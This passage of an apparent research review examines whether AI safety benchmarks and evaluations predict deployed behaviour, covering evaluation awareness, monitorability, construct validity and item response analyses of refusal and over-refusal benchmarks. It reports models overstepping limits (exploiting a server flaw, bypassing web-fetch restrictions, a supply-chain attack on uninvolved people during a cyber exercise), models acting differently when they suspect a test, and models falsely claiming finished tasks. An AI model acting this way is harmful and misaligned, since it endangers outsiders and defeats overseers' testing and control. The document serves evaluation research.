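Sheahan and Carroll used two additional models to examine where WildChat fails. They identified six kinds of misbehaviour as most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that number, because they also report an average error of only 3.6-fold across eight misalignment categories, including these six. But the direction of the result makes sense, since about 67% of the sampled conversations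 had at most two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

WildChat is therefore reasonable evidence about chat but poor evidence about agents. It may also be better evidence about OpenAI's models than about others, because it consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI models. Outsiders can't check this without the other companies' private data.

### How easily models recognise tests

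Even when a test contains the right kinds of request, it may look like a test. Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They collected its transcripts from real use, simulated deployment and traditional evaluations, which included tests of scheming, impossible coding tasks and competition mathematics. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how its overseers work.

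| What the monitor looked for | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript looks like a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about its oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The rates for simulated conversations were all within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. This comparison may make the method look slightly better than it is, because the simulations continued GPT-5.2's own conversations. A forecast for a new model has to continue conversations with an older model, and the new model might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style.

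The classifier relied mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Its near-perfect record on tests shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise them when asked, but a model working on a task may never assess whether it is being tested. Stated awareness of being tested was much rarer.

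*Evaluation Awareness* reports the same gap in Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that it was aware of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor's figures were 72% and 11%. Recognition rose while disclosure fell, so someone counting only the models' statements would have wrongly concluded that recognition had fallen.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has studied the related problem of monitoring AI agents at work. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), overseers typically have one agent review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make such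 monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. According to cheema, Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to measure how often the model did act on it. In 43% of transcripts, the model's internal workings suggested that awareness of a test had affected a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

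The reweighting formula shows why that estimate is needed. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time when it does not. If it is suspicious in 95% of test runs, its failure rate in the test will be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5%, or 1.2%. If it is suspicious in only 5% of real conversations, its failure rate in use will be 4.8%. If the model failed equally often whether or not it suspected a test, a property that cheema calls "evaluation invariance", how often it was suspicious would not affect its overall failure rate.

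An evaluator could look separately at the runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test, but 1,000 runs would include only about 50 of them. Even if the model passed all 50, its true failure rate in such cases could be as high as 6%. The bias can also go the other way, since Hsu and Arnesen found worse behaviour in tests than in comparable real use. Experiments that changed models' awareness of being tested had mixed effects.

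### Tests that acted on real websites

Giving a model access to the real internet makes a test more realistic, but it lets the model do real damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude should not have taken. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. US government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

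A more serious case occurred in UK AISI's own tests in July 2026. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was then standard, and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that it attempted a supply-chain attack on people who had nothing to do with the task. Such an attack reaches a target through software or suppliers that the target trusts.

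These runs are hard to classify as either test or deployment. The consequences were real, but evaluators had set the task and removed the safeguards. A test's ecological validity depends on whether its conditions match those of an intended use, so real consequences alone do not establish it. Nine runs out of 43 is 21% (95% interval about 11% to 35%), but this rate describes one exercise with one configuration of the model.

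Anthropic argued in a September 2026 assessment of other cybersecurity incidents that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In the reweighting formula, the failure rate on requests for cyberattacks may be high, but these requests are a very small share of ordinary use. This argument is reasonable for most customers, but not for a security company that uses the model to attack its clients' systems with their permission, because such requests would make up much of its traffic and its setting would resemble UK AISI's.

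Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the exercise in a simulated environment to test whether the incident can be discounted because the model thought its targets were part of a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. In the September assessment, Anthropic had edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

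Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems right as a default, since in the original incident the model attacked real people while believing the situation was simulated. But nobody was in danger in the recreated exercises, so they cannot establish how often the model would attack if it were certain that its victims were real.

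UK AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Both changes protect outsiders, but they make the tests less like the settings in which agents work.

### Imitating an agent's tools

A convincing imitation of the outside world could make tests both safe and realistic. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. When the model being tested called a tool, a second model simulated the tool's output.

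They let the second model look up what happened in the original task, use a copy of the code as it had been at the time, search a database of past tool results and read from network services without changing anything. To measure realism, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated one half the time. This judge picked it 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it.

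The 49.5% figure means that this judge could not distinguish the two, but a more capable model might. Small details could also change behaviour without revealing the simulation. The misbehaviour rates are better evidence, as they were similar in simulated and real tasks when GPT-5.4 repeated its own work. This case is easy to simulate because the model often repeats its original tool calls, whose results are available. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the record of the original task is less useful when a new model takes a different path. A new model that misbehaves in unfamiliar ways is likely to take such a path.

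### Can model-level tests support claims about deployment?

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, turn these difficulties into a general argument. They write deployed behaviour as:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour and M is the model's weights. S is the scaffolding, which includes the prompt, memory, tools and user interface. C is the context, meaning the users, the kind of task and the people who oversee it.

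Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that helps clinicians. One hospital system passes each question, such as one about a drug interaction, straight to the model and shows its first answer. Another uses the same model but requires it to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Both systems use the same weights, so testing the weights alone cannot show which is safer. The researchers conclude that developers should state the level at which they collected their evidence, from the model itself, through single responses and longer interactions, up to a full deployment.

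They support the argument with an audit of 16 benchmarks. Two outside coders checked whether each benchmark scored eight features of interaction, such as asking for clarification or keeping track of what a user said earlier. None scored whether a response helps the user verify it, and only one even partly covered whether the user can steer how the model works. Using real data did not guarantee a realistic test, since WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations but scores single responses against checklists.

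Vishwarupe and colleagues answer four objections. One is that tests of models are the only kind that researchers can repeat cheaply and compare across companies. They reply that this favours comparability over validity, and that evaluators could keep both by running every model in the same fixed set of scaffolds. That would help, but the choice of scaffolds could still favour one model, just as the mix of requests can.

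Another objection is that companies already study their deployed products. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree, but say that measures such as clicks, user retention and completed tasks serve the company's goals and do not show whether users can check what they are told. This reply is too broad, because OpenAI uses graders to check real ChatGPT conversations for deception and harmful content. Their stronger point is that the field has no shared standard for such studies, and outsiders rarely see the data.

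Critics could also object to the audit's small sample, or to its eight features, which may reflect the interests of researchers who study how people use computers. The audit began with 11 benchmarks, and adding five more did not change the pattern. But Vishwarupe and colleagues chose the benchmarks for their relevance, and few are mainly about safety, so the audit is weak evidence of how common the gaps are among safety benchmarks. They accept that a different list of features would give a different audit. The example of the two hospital systems does not depend on the sample or the features.

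Vishwarupe and colleagues tested whether scaffolding matters in practice. They ran three models in four scaffolds, from a plain chatbot to one whose prompt told the model to help users verify its answers, and had coders rate 180 transcripts. On a scale from 0 to 2, the verification prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for verification support from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 in every scaffold, and Llama 4 Scout did best as a plain chatbot. These results suggest that the same scaffold can affect models differently, so tests of the models alone may not rank them correctly. However, there were only about 15 transcripts for each combination of model and scaffold. The prompt also asked directly for verification support, so a safety outcome such as refusals might respond differently.

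The central argument is sound, but the word "alone" limits it. The argument refutes the claim that a model is safe wherever people use it, but it doesn't show that tests of a model are uninformative once the evaluator knows something about the scaffolding and context. When OpenAI kept both close to ChatGPT's, it correctly predicted the direction of most large changes. With WildChat, the context was much less similar, and the predictions were worse but still better than chance. Evaluators can therefore measure how far a result carries over, one kind of difference at a time.

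Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that papers report a profile of results instead of a single alignment score, and state which deployed configurations the evidence covers. The fictional developer whose model refused 980 of 1,000 harmful requests might state that the result covers only single English messages sent to the default chat product with its usual filters on. A customer who wants to give the model a web browser and a different system prompt would then know that nobody has tested that product.

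## Construct validity and the general-purpose model

A developer could answer Vishwarupe and colleagues by testing the exact product that customers use. That would still leave open whether the score measures the attribute in the benchmark's name, which is the question of construct validity. Bean and colleagues found widespread gaps in the evidence on this question for language-model benchmarks. The case against reading a benchmark score as a measure of a general-purpose model has three premises:

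1. A score measures an attribute only if someone has defined the attribute and the attribute drives the responses.
2. A general-purpose model has no bounded set of uses from which to draw a representative sample of test items.
3. Across models, scores often follow general ability or the format of the test instead of the named attribute.

If all three hold, a benchmark score is weak evidence that one model has more of a safety attribute, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, than another.

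### Defining the attribute

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe how to turn a vague concept into a number. Their example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator first chooses the groups and lists the wording that counts as demeaning, such as comparing people to animals or to a disease. The next step is to build a tool that counts these patterns in a system's outputs. Because the definition is written down, people who know nothing about classifiers can debate it, for example by pointing out that the list leaves out common slurs.

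Benchmark developers are often vague about the construct they want to measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked up what each of 56 benchmarks was meant to measure. The descriptions varied so much that the researchers had to sort the benchmarks under broad labels. For example, they put a "content safety dataset" and a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" under "safety detection".

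The requirement that the attribute cause the responses comes from Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition of validity. Wallach and colleagues have a weaker requirement, since they also accept a definition in which the observations make up the concept, as demeaning phrases make up demeaning text.

The causal requirement matters when the claim is about a tendency. A developer who says that a model tends to refuse harmful requests expects it to refuse requests that aren't in the test. The test gives some reason to expect this if a single tendency produces all the refusals, but if many unrelated habits produce them, the score only shows how many of the test requests the model refused.

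### A model without a fixed list of uses

The doubt about sampling is older than today's chat models. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticised two benchmarks that researchers treated as measures of general ability, ImageNet (a collection of labelled pictures) and GLUE (a set of English-language tasks). They argued that no finite dataset can represent "vision" or "language" as a whole.

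GLUE's creators chose its tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues, partly based on licensing, file format and whether existing systems had room to improve. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Although a bigger collection would fill some of these gaps, Raji and colleagues thought the idea of a general benchmark was the mistake. They wanted benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated context, like the shared tests that researchers introduced for speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s.

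Safety benchmarks have the same difficulty because nobody can list most of the situations a chat model will face. A driving examiner can do this for a new driver, but a chat model's users may ask about anything in any language, and new uses will appear next year.

A test does not always have to sample every use of a model. If a single tendency governed all of a model's replies to harmful requests, a few dozen good items might reveal it, however many uses the model had. Broad sampling matters most when there is no such tendency. Researchers have begun to look for one by comparing the results of many models on many tests.

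### Safety scores that follow general ability

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them, so the subject of a test made little difference. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component of variation among models and a second that is hard to distinguish from noise. These results may exaggerate how similar the benchmarks are because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task.

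In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in safety benchmarks. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and medical knowledge, and found the weighted sum that varied most from model to model. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, and they used it to measure general ability. They then correlated it with safety scores, arranged so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

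| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated items | Answering correctly when the passage gives the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous items | Not guessing from stereotypes when it doesn't | −0.37 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | −0.31 |
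| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity items | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

*Safetywashing* found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were strongly correlated with general ability. It warns of the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. A developer could train a larger model, get a higher score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA and advertise it as progress on safety.

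These correlations do not prove that a benchmark measures only ability. Companies that can afford larger models may also spend more on safety training, in which case ability and safety would rise together even if they were separate properties. A score may also correlate with ability because the danger itself increases with ability. More capable models know more about biological weapons, so WMDP scores should correlate strongly with ability. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

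Sometimes the scoring rule creates the relation. A model is well calibrated if it is right about as often as its stated confidence implies. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). For a model that always states confidence c and is right with frequency a:

Brier score = (a − c)² + a × (1 − a)

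Only the (a − c)² term concerns calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and whose confidence is always 60% is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but whose confidence is always 85% has a Brier score of about 0.06. Lower scores are better, so the second model scores better despite being less well calibrated. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with a measure based on the calibration term alone.

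### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

Benchmarks that measure the same attribute should rank models in a similar order and agree less with benchmarks of other attributes. Campbell and Fiske introduced this reasoning for psychological tests, and Desai and colleagues applied it to 53 models. Of their 56 benchmarks, 17 were about capabilities such as reasoning and 39 about safety concepts such as refusal, bias and privacy.

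They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they could not trust. Four were saturated, and the other four rewarded formatting more than accuracy. One of these required one-word replies, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two-word answers, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

They calculated the Spearman correlation between the model rankings for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability concepts than for safety concepts. Many pairs of refusal, safety detection or bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. A model that ranked high on one bias benchmark could therefore rank low on another.

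They also compared answers to individual items on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer as a pass or a fail. For this they used item response theory, in which the chance of a pass depends on both the test taker and the item. In the simplest version:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's level of the trait and b is the item's difficulty. A model whose level equals the difficulty passes half the time, and a model two units above it passes 88% of the time. The trait is "latent", so researchers cannot observe it and have to estimate it from the pattern of passes and fails.

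For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid 20% of the answers and predicted them using two methods. One assumed that each AI model had a single trait level for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate level for each. They judged the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing answer has a higher predicted chance of passing than a randomly chosen failing one. If separate levels barely improve the AUC, one trait describes the two benchmarks about as well as two traits do.

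| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, usually because they look dangerous. All the gains are small, partly because both methods also use each item's difficulty, which predicts many answers by itself. But like the rankings, the gains show less agreement among safety benchmarks than among capability benchmarks.

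Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement between benchmarks as proof of bad design. "Bias" may cover several unrelated faults, and two benchmarks could each measure a different one well. A reader who sees only the word "bias" beside a score would not know which fault was measured.

Among the capability benchmarks, by contrast, rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched one another, so the two labels may not refer to separate skills. General ability could explain this, and the study did not remove its effect before comparing rankings.

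Eight of the nine main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, so old models alone do not explain the findings. The gap between capability and safety concepts was wider among the later models (0.38) than among the earlier ones (0.21).

### Agreement that comes from format

Two benchmarks may also agree because they share a scoring format. Desai and colleagues tested this with a regression that predicted how closely pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would agree, based on whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, exact-match short answer, and free reply marked by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When the researchers reduced the formats to two, replies marked by a language model and everything else, the format coefficient rose to 0.526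 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero.

These numbers should be interpreted with caution because concept and format overlapped heavily. A language model graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so it is hard to tell whether two refusal benchmarks agree because both concern refusal or because both use an automated judge. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks may also agree because scores on both rise with general ability, and this agreement could appear in the regression as an effect of format.

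The bias benchmarks provide cleaner evidence. Several of them score gender and race separately. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores for different targets on the same benchmark than between scores for the same target on different benchmarks.

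BBQ, one of these benchmarks, may not mainly measure bias. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23) than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. This matters because Desai and colleagues list BBQ accuracy as the only bias benchmark used in the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

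In the earlier results from Ren and colleagues, BBQ scores rose with general ability on items where the passage gives the answer, but not on ambiguous items like the one about the gym. Desai and colleagues averaged the two kinds, so the unambiguous items may account for much of the link with reasoning. Developers could partly remedy this by reporting the two scores separately, which requires no extra testing.

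### HarmBench, item by item

Different refusal benchmarks might disagree even if each measured a single tendency well. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues looked for such a tendency within one benchmark, HarmBench, using the answers of 81 models to 398 items. They took the data from HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard. The leaderboard has three other datasets that test refusal, but almost every model passed almost every item in them.

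They fitted several item response models to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the rest. Some of these had one trait. Another had three, for direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They compared the predictions by log-loss:

log-loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability given to each actual answer)

N is the number of answers. If the predicted chance of a pass is 90% and the AI model passes, the answer adds 0.105 to the sum. If the predicted chance was 10%, a pass adds 2.303, so log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The table's last column converts each log-loss into a typical probability (a geometric mean). The first two rows are simple baselines.

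| Prediction method | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every item | 0.693 | 50% |
| The overall pass rate (67%) for every item | 0.634 | 53% |
| Best model with one trait | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three traits, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, by type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

Three traits predicted better than one in all five random splits of the data, but one trait and the properties of the items provided about five-sixths of the improvement over the overall pass rate.

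Copyright accounts for much of the remaining difference. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, not on whether it classifies the request as harmful. The traits for direct requests and longer scenarios correlated at 0.785, while the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one in every split, but the gap was much smaller (0.278 compared with 0.293).

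In the one-trait results, a version that let some items separate strong and weak models more sharply than others had a log-loss of 0.470. A simpler version that treated all items as equally sharp did much better, at 0.330. The simpler version is a special case of the flexible one, so the flexible one should fit its own training data at least as well, but the reported fit statistics show that it did not. The software probably failed to find the best fit, so a better one-trait model than the one in the table may exist. Three traits still did better than one when all items were treated as equally sharp, with a log-loss of 0.263 compared with 0.330.

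In a second test, Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by their estimated overall tendency to refuse, and found that the matched models were not equally likely to pass 13 of the items. When the researchers instead matched models by their estimated tendency to refuse each type of request, only one of these differences remained. An apparent difference between developers can therefore arise from combining different behaviours into one estimate. The separate estimates may also hide real differences, because they come from the same items being checked.

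The study does not show that HarmBench measures exactly three things, since seven traits predicted about as well as three. It also did not test whether a tendency to refuse causes the answers. Stewart and colleagues say they did not need to, because the total cannot measure one attribute if it takes several traits to account for the answers. They are right about the total, but each part might still measure a real tendency. The results may also depend on how the replies were graded. HELM used two AI judges, and the researchers counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it a perfect mark.

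In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks and found closer agreement between some of them. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another refusal benchmark, had a correlation of 0.89. Across all eight benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

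The groupings do not match the benchmarks' stated subjects. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, but only three of these belong to the refusal factor. One of the other two, AdvBench, shares the contextual-harm factor with a health benchmark. AdvBench and the health benchmark were the only ones that graded replies by matching set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect the grading method.

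### Two tests with almost the same ranking

Sheahan and Carroll found that tests using everyday WildChat conversations and Petri's high-stakes scenarios put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order (a rank correlation of 0.973). They suggested that the models may have a general tendency that also shows when the stakes are high, or that common faults may dominate Petri's overall score.

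Details of the WildChat test make the explanation based on common faults easier to believe. The judge had no list of faults to look for and decided only whether a reply contained anything it considered misaligned, so a general impression of quality could easily have influenced the result. The judge was also an OpenAI model and might have favoured OpenAI's other models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it too came from OpenAI, so the agreement shows that the ranking was consistent without ruling out a shared bias.

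Release dates may also contribute to the agreement between the two tests. Their scores followed similar trends over time, and any two measures that share a trend will tend to rank older and newer models in the same order. Comparing models released within a few months of one another would test the agreement more strictly. Researchers could also score Petri's high-stakes failures separately from its everyday ones and see which scores the WildChat ranking matches more closely.

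### Methods made for people

Psychometricians developed these methods for large groups of people, often thousands of test takers answering far fewer items. Stewart and colleagues had 81 models and 398 items. With so few models, an item may perfectly separate the strong from the weak by chance, and the estimate of how sharply it separates them then grows without limit.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this instability by splitting their set of models in half and fitting each half separately. The 25 HarmBench items that seemed sharpest in one half kept only 38% of their estimated sharpness in the other. Adding assumptions that made extreme values less likely raised the figure to 76%.

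Models are also related to one another. Developers build new versions from old ones and train them on overlapping data, so ten models from one family provide less information than ten unrelated models. A standard approximation, for averages over families of equal size, is:

effective number of models = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family and r is the correlation within families. If 50 models come in families of five and r is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 17 unrelated models. Desai and colleagues allow for such relations by resampling whole families when they calculate uncertainty. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that they may have inflated the differences between OpenAI and Anthropic.

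Another complication is that a language model may have been trained on an entire benchmark, whereas a pupil may only occasionally see a leaked exam. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists contamination and formatting quirks among the factors that can affect scores but aren't part of the ability a test is meant to measure. If some models have been trained on some of the items, the extra items they pass could look like evidence of a separate trait.

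It is also unclear which population of models the results describe. A publisher can try out a school test on a random sample of a country's ten-year-olds, but AI researchers use whichever models they can get, and their choice affects the traits they find. A sample with many small, weak models will make general ability look more important. If a sample includes only the newest models, scores may be so near the ceiling that no trait is visible.

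These methods describe differences between models, not what happens inside any one of them. If developers trained an equally strong tendency to refuse into every model, that tendency would produce all the refusals, but a factor analysis could not detect it because the models would not differ. The lack of a common trait is therefore weaker evidence against a tendency to refuse than it may seem. Strengthening or weakening the tendency in a single model would test for it more directly.

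### What the argument leaves standing

A score can be useful even if its parts have no common cause. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns, adds up marks for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. Desai and colleagues mention it as a measure whose parts need not correlate. A safety score could likewise summarise several separate dangers, and weak correlations between them would not count against it.

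The developer would then have to justify which dangers to include and how much weight to give each. In HarmBench, copyright makes up a quarter of the score because it has a quarter of the items. Suppose one model refuses 40% of the copyright requests and 90% of the others, while another refuses 85% and 75%. Both score about 77.5%, but the second complies with two and a half times as many of the other harmful requests.

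Some safety benchmarks do seem to measure one thing. Assuming a single underlying trait described results on pairs of over-refusal benchmarks almost as well as assuming two. Rankings on one of these benchmarks, OR-Bench, also agreed much more closely with other over-refusal benchmarks than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The over-refusal benchmarks all used the same automated judge, which might have increased their agreement, but a different judge gave similar results. It probably helps that over-refusal is a narrow concept, since the requests are harmless and every refusal is therefore a mistake.

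Refusal scores are harder to interpret. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on a difficult over-refusal benchmark, where higher scores meant fewer mistaken refusals. This suggests that high refusal scores partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

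Narrow claims are also defensible. For example, the claim that a model refused 95% of HarmBench's direct requests needs accurate grading but no theory of refusal. Stewart and colleagues recommend keeping the different behaviours separate for this reason, and Raji and colleagues also favoured benchmarks with limited scope. However, narrow claims don't cover requests outside the test, which regulators usually want to know about.

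A score may also predict behaviour without measuring a single construct. Even if Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults, it could still help a buyer choose the model that will show fewer of them. The buyer would need evidence from deployment that the prediction holds, and new evidence when developers change their training.

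## Which validity subtypes transfer to benchmark-based safety claims

People can turn the Design Science Validity Framework into a list of questions to ask before relying on a benchmark score. Larsen and colleagues built the framework for design science and tested it on that field's projects, so applying it to safety benchmarks is an inference. The evidence for this inference comes from studies of other questions, such as how well simulated conversations forecast misbehaviour in ChatGPT, and it is stronger for some validity subtypes than for others.

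A validity subtype transfers if its question makes sense for a claim based on a fixed benchmark and someone can realistically get the evidence to answer it. The claim must be written down before anyone asks these questions. Larsen and colleagues note that some common evaluation procedures are used to test several unstated claims at once, which leaves readers unsure what the researchers validated.

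| Subtype | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity (not in the framework) | What does the score measure? | A written definition, human checks of the grader, and closer agreement with tests of the same attribute than with tests of other attributes |
| Predictive | Do scores forecast what models later do in use? | Forecasts registered before release, then failure rates from deployment |
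| Concurrent | Does this model do better than a named rival? | Both models' replies to the same items, under the same conditions |
| Instance | How does the test's content compare with that of an established test? | A side-by-side list of the harms each test covers |
| Theory | Do the items and scoring fit an account of how the harm arises? | A reason from the theory for each design choice, and specialists' opinions of those reasons |
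| Model | Do the tasks match the steps of a threat model? | A list of the steps, showing which ones no task covers |
| Method | Did the builders follow a recognised procedure? | Records of each step, including known faults that remain |
| Causal efficacy | Which part of the model or product produced the score? | Scores from versions that differ only in that part |
| Causal characteristic | How does that part change the product's features? | Expert ratings of versions with and without it |
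| Ecological | Does the result hold in the setting the claim names? | Results from that setting, with its users, prompts and tools |
| External | Does the result hold in more than one setting? | Results from every setting the claim covers |

### What the score measures

The framework does not include the first question in the table, and the answers to most of the others depend on the answer to that one. A grader that counts a stock phrase as a refusal can make the less safe of two models look safer, however carefully the evaluator compares them.

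*Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. The survey deliberately included known kinds of failure, so the share for the whole field may differ. The paper recommends a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a developer may deploy a system. Alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, and equals 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Even an alpha of 1 would not show that the score measures the right thing, because raters can agree perfectly about conversations with an unrealistic simulated user.

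An easier check is to score an agent that does nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study in which such agents passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks. The problem could be worse for safety, since an agent that never acts never breaks a rule and would get full marks on a benchmark that only counts violations.

### Comparisons with other models and with deployment

Concurrent validity transfers well to comparisons of models on the same items. Larsen and colleagues list "a recent version of the artifact performs better than the previous version(s)" among the usual claims of design science, and developers often say the same about their models. Using the same items also makes the comparison more precise. If b is the number of items that only the new model passes, c the number that only the old model passes, and n the total, then:

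standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose the old model fails 60 of 1,000 requests and the new one fails 20 of those 60 and no others. The new model's refusal rate is four percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.62 points. If each model had answered a separate random set of 1,000 requests, the standard error would have been 0.87 points.

This comparison also needs equal numbers of attempts and a grader that makes similar errors on both models, as Chouldechova and colleagues showed for jailbreaks. The result covers only what the items score. Larsen and colleagues credit shared benchmarks with major advances in computer vision and language processing, but warn that these benchmarks may have limited the resulting models' practical applications and disadvantaged criteria such as fairness.

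The framework separates concurrent from predictive validity by the date of the reference results. For benchmarks, the date the benchmark became public is more useful, because any model with later training data may have seen the items. The date of a model's replies can't rule out this leakage, since an evaluator can rerun an old model at any time. A fixed benchmark therefore tends to provide weaker evidence about each new generation of models.

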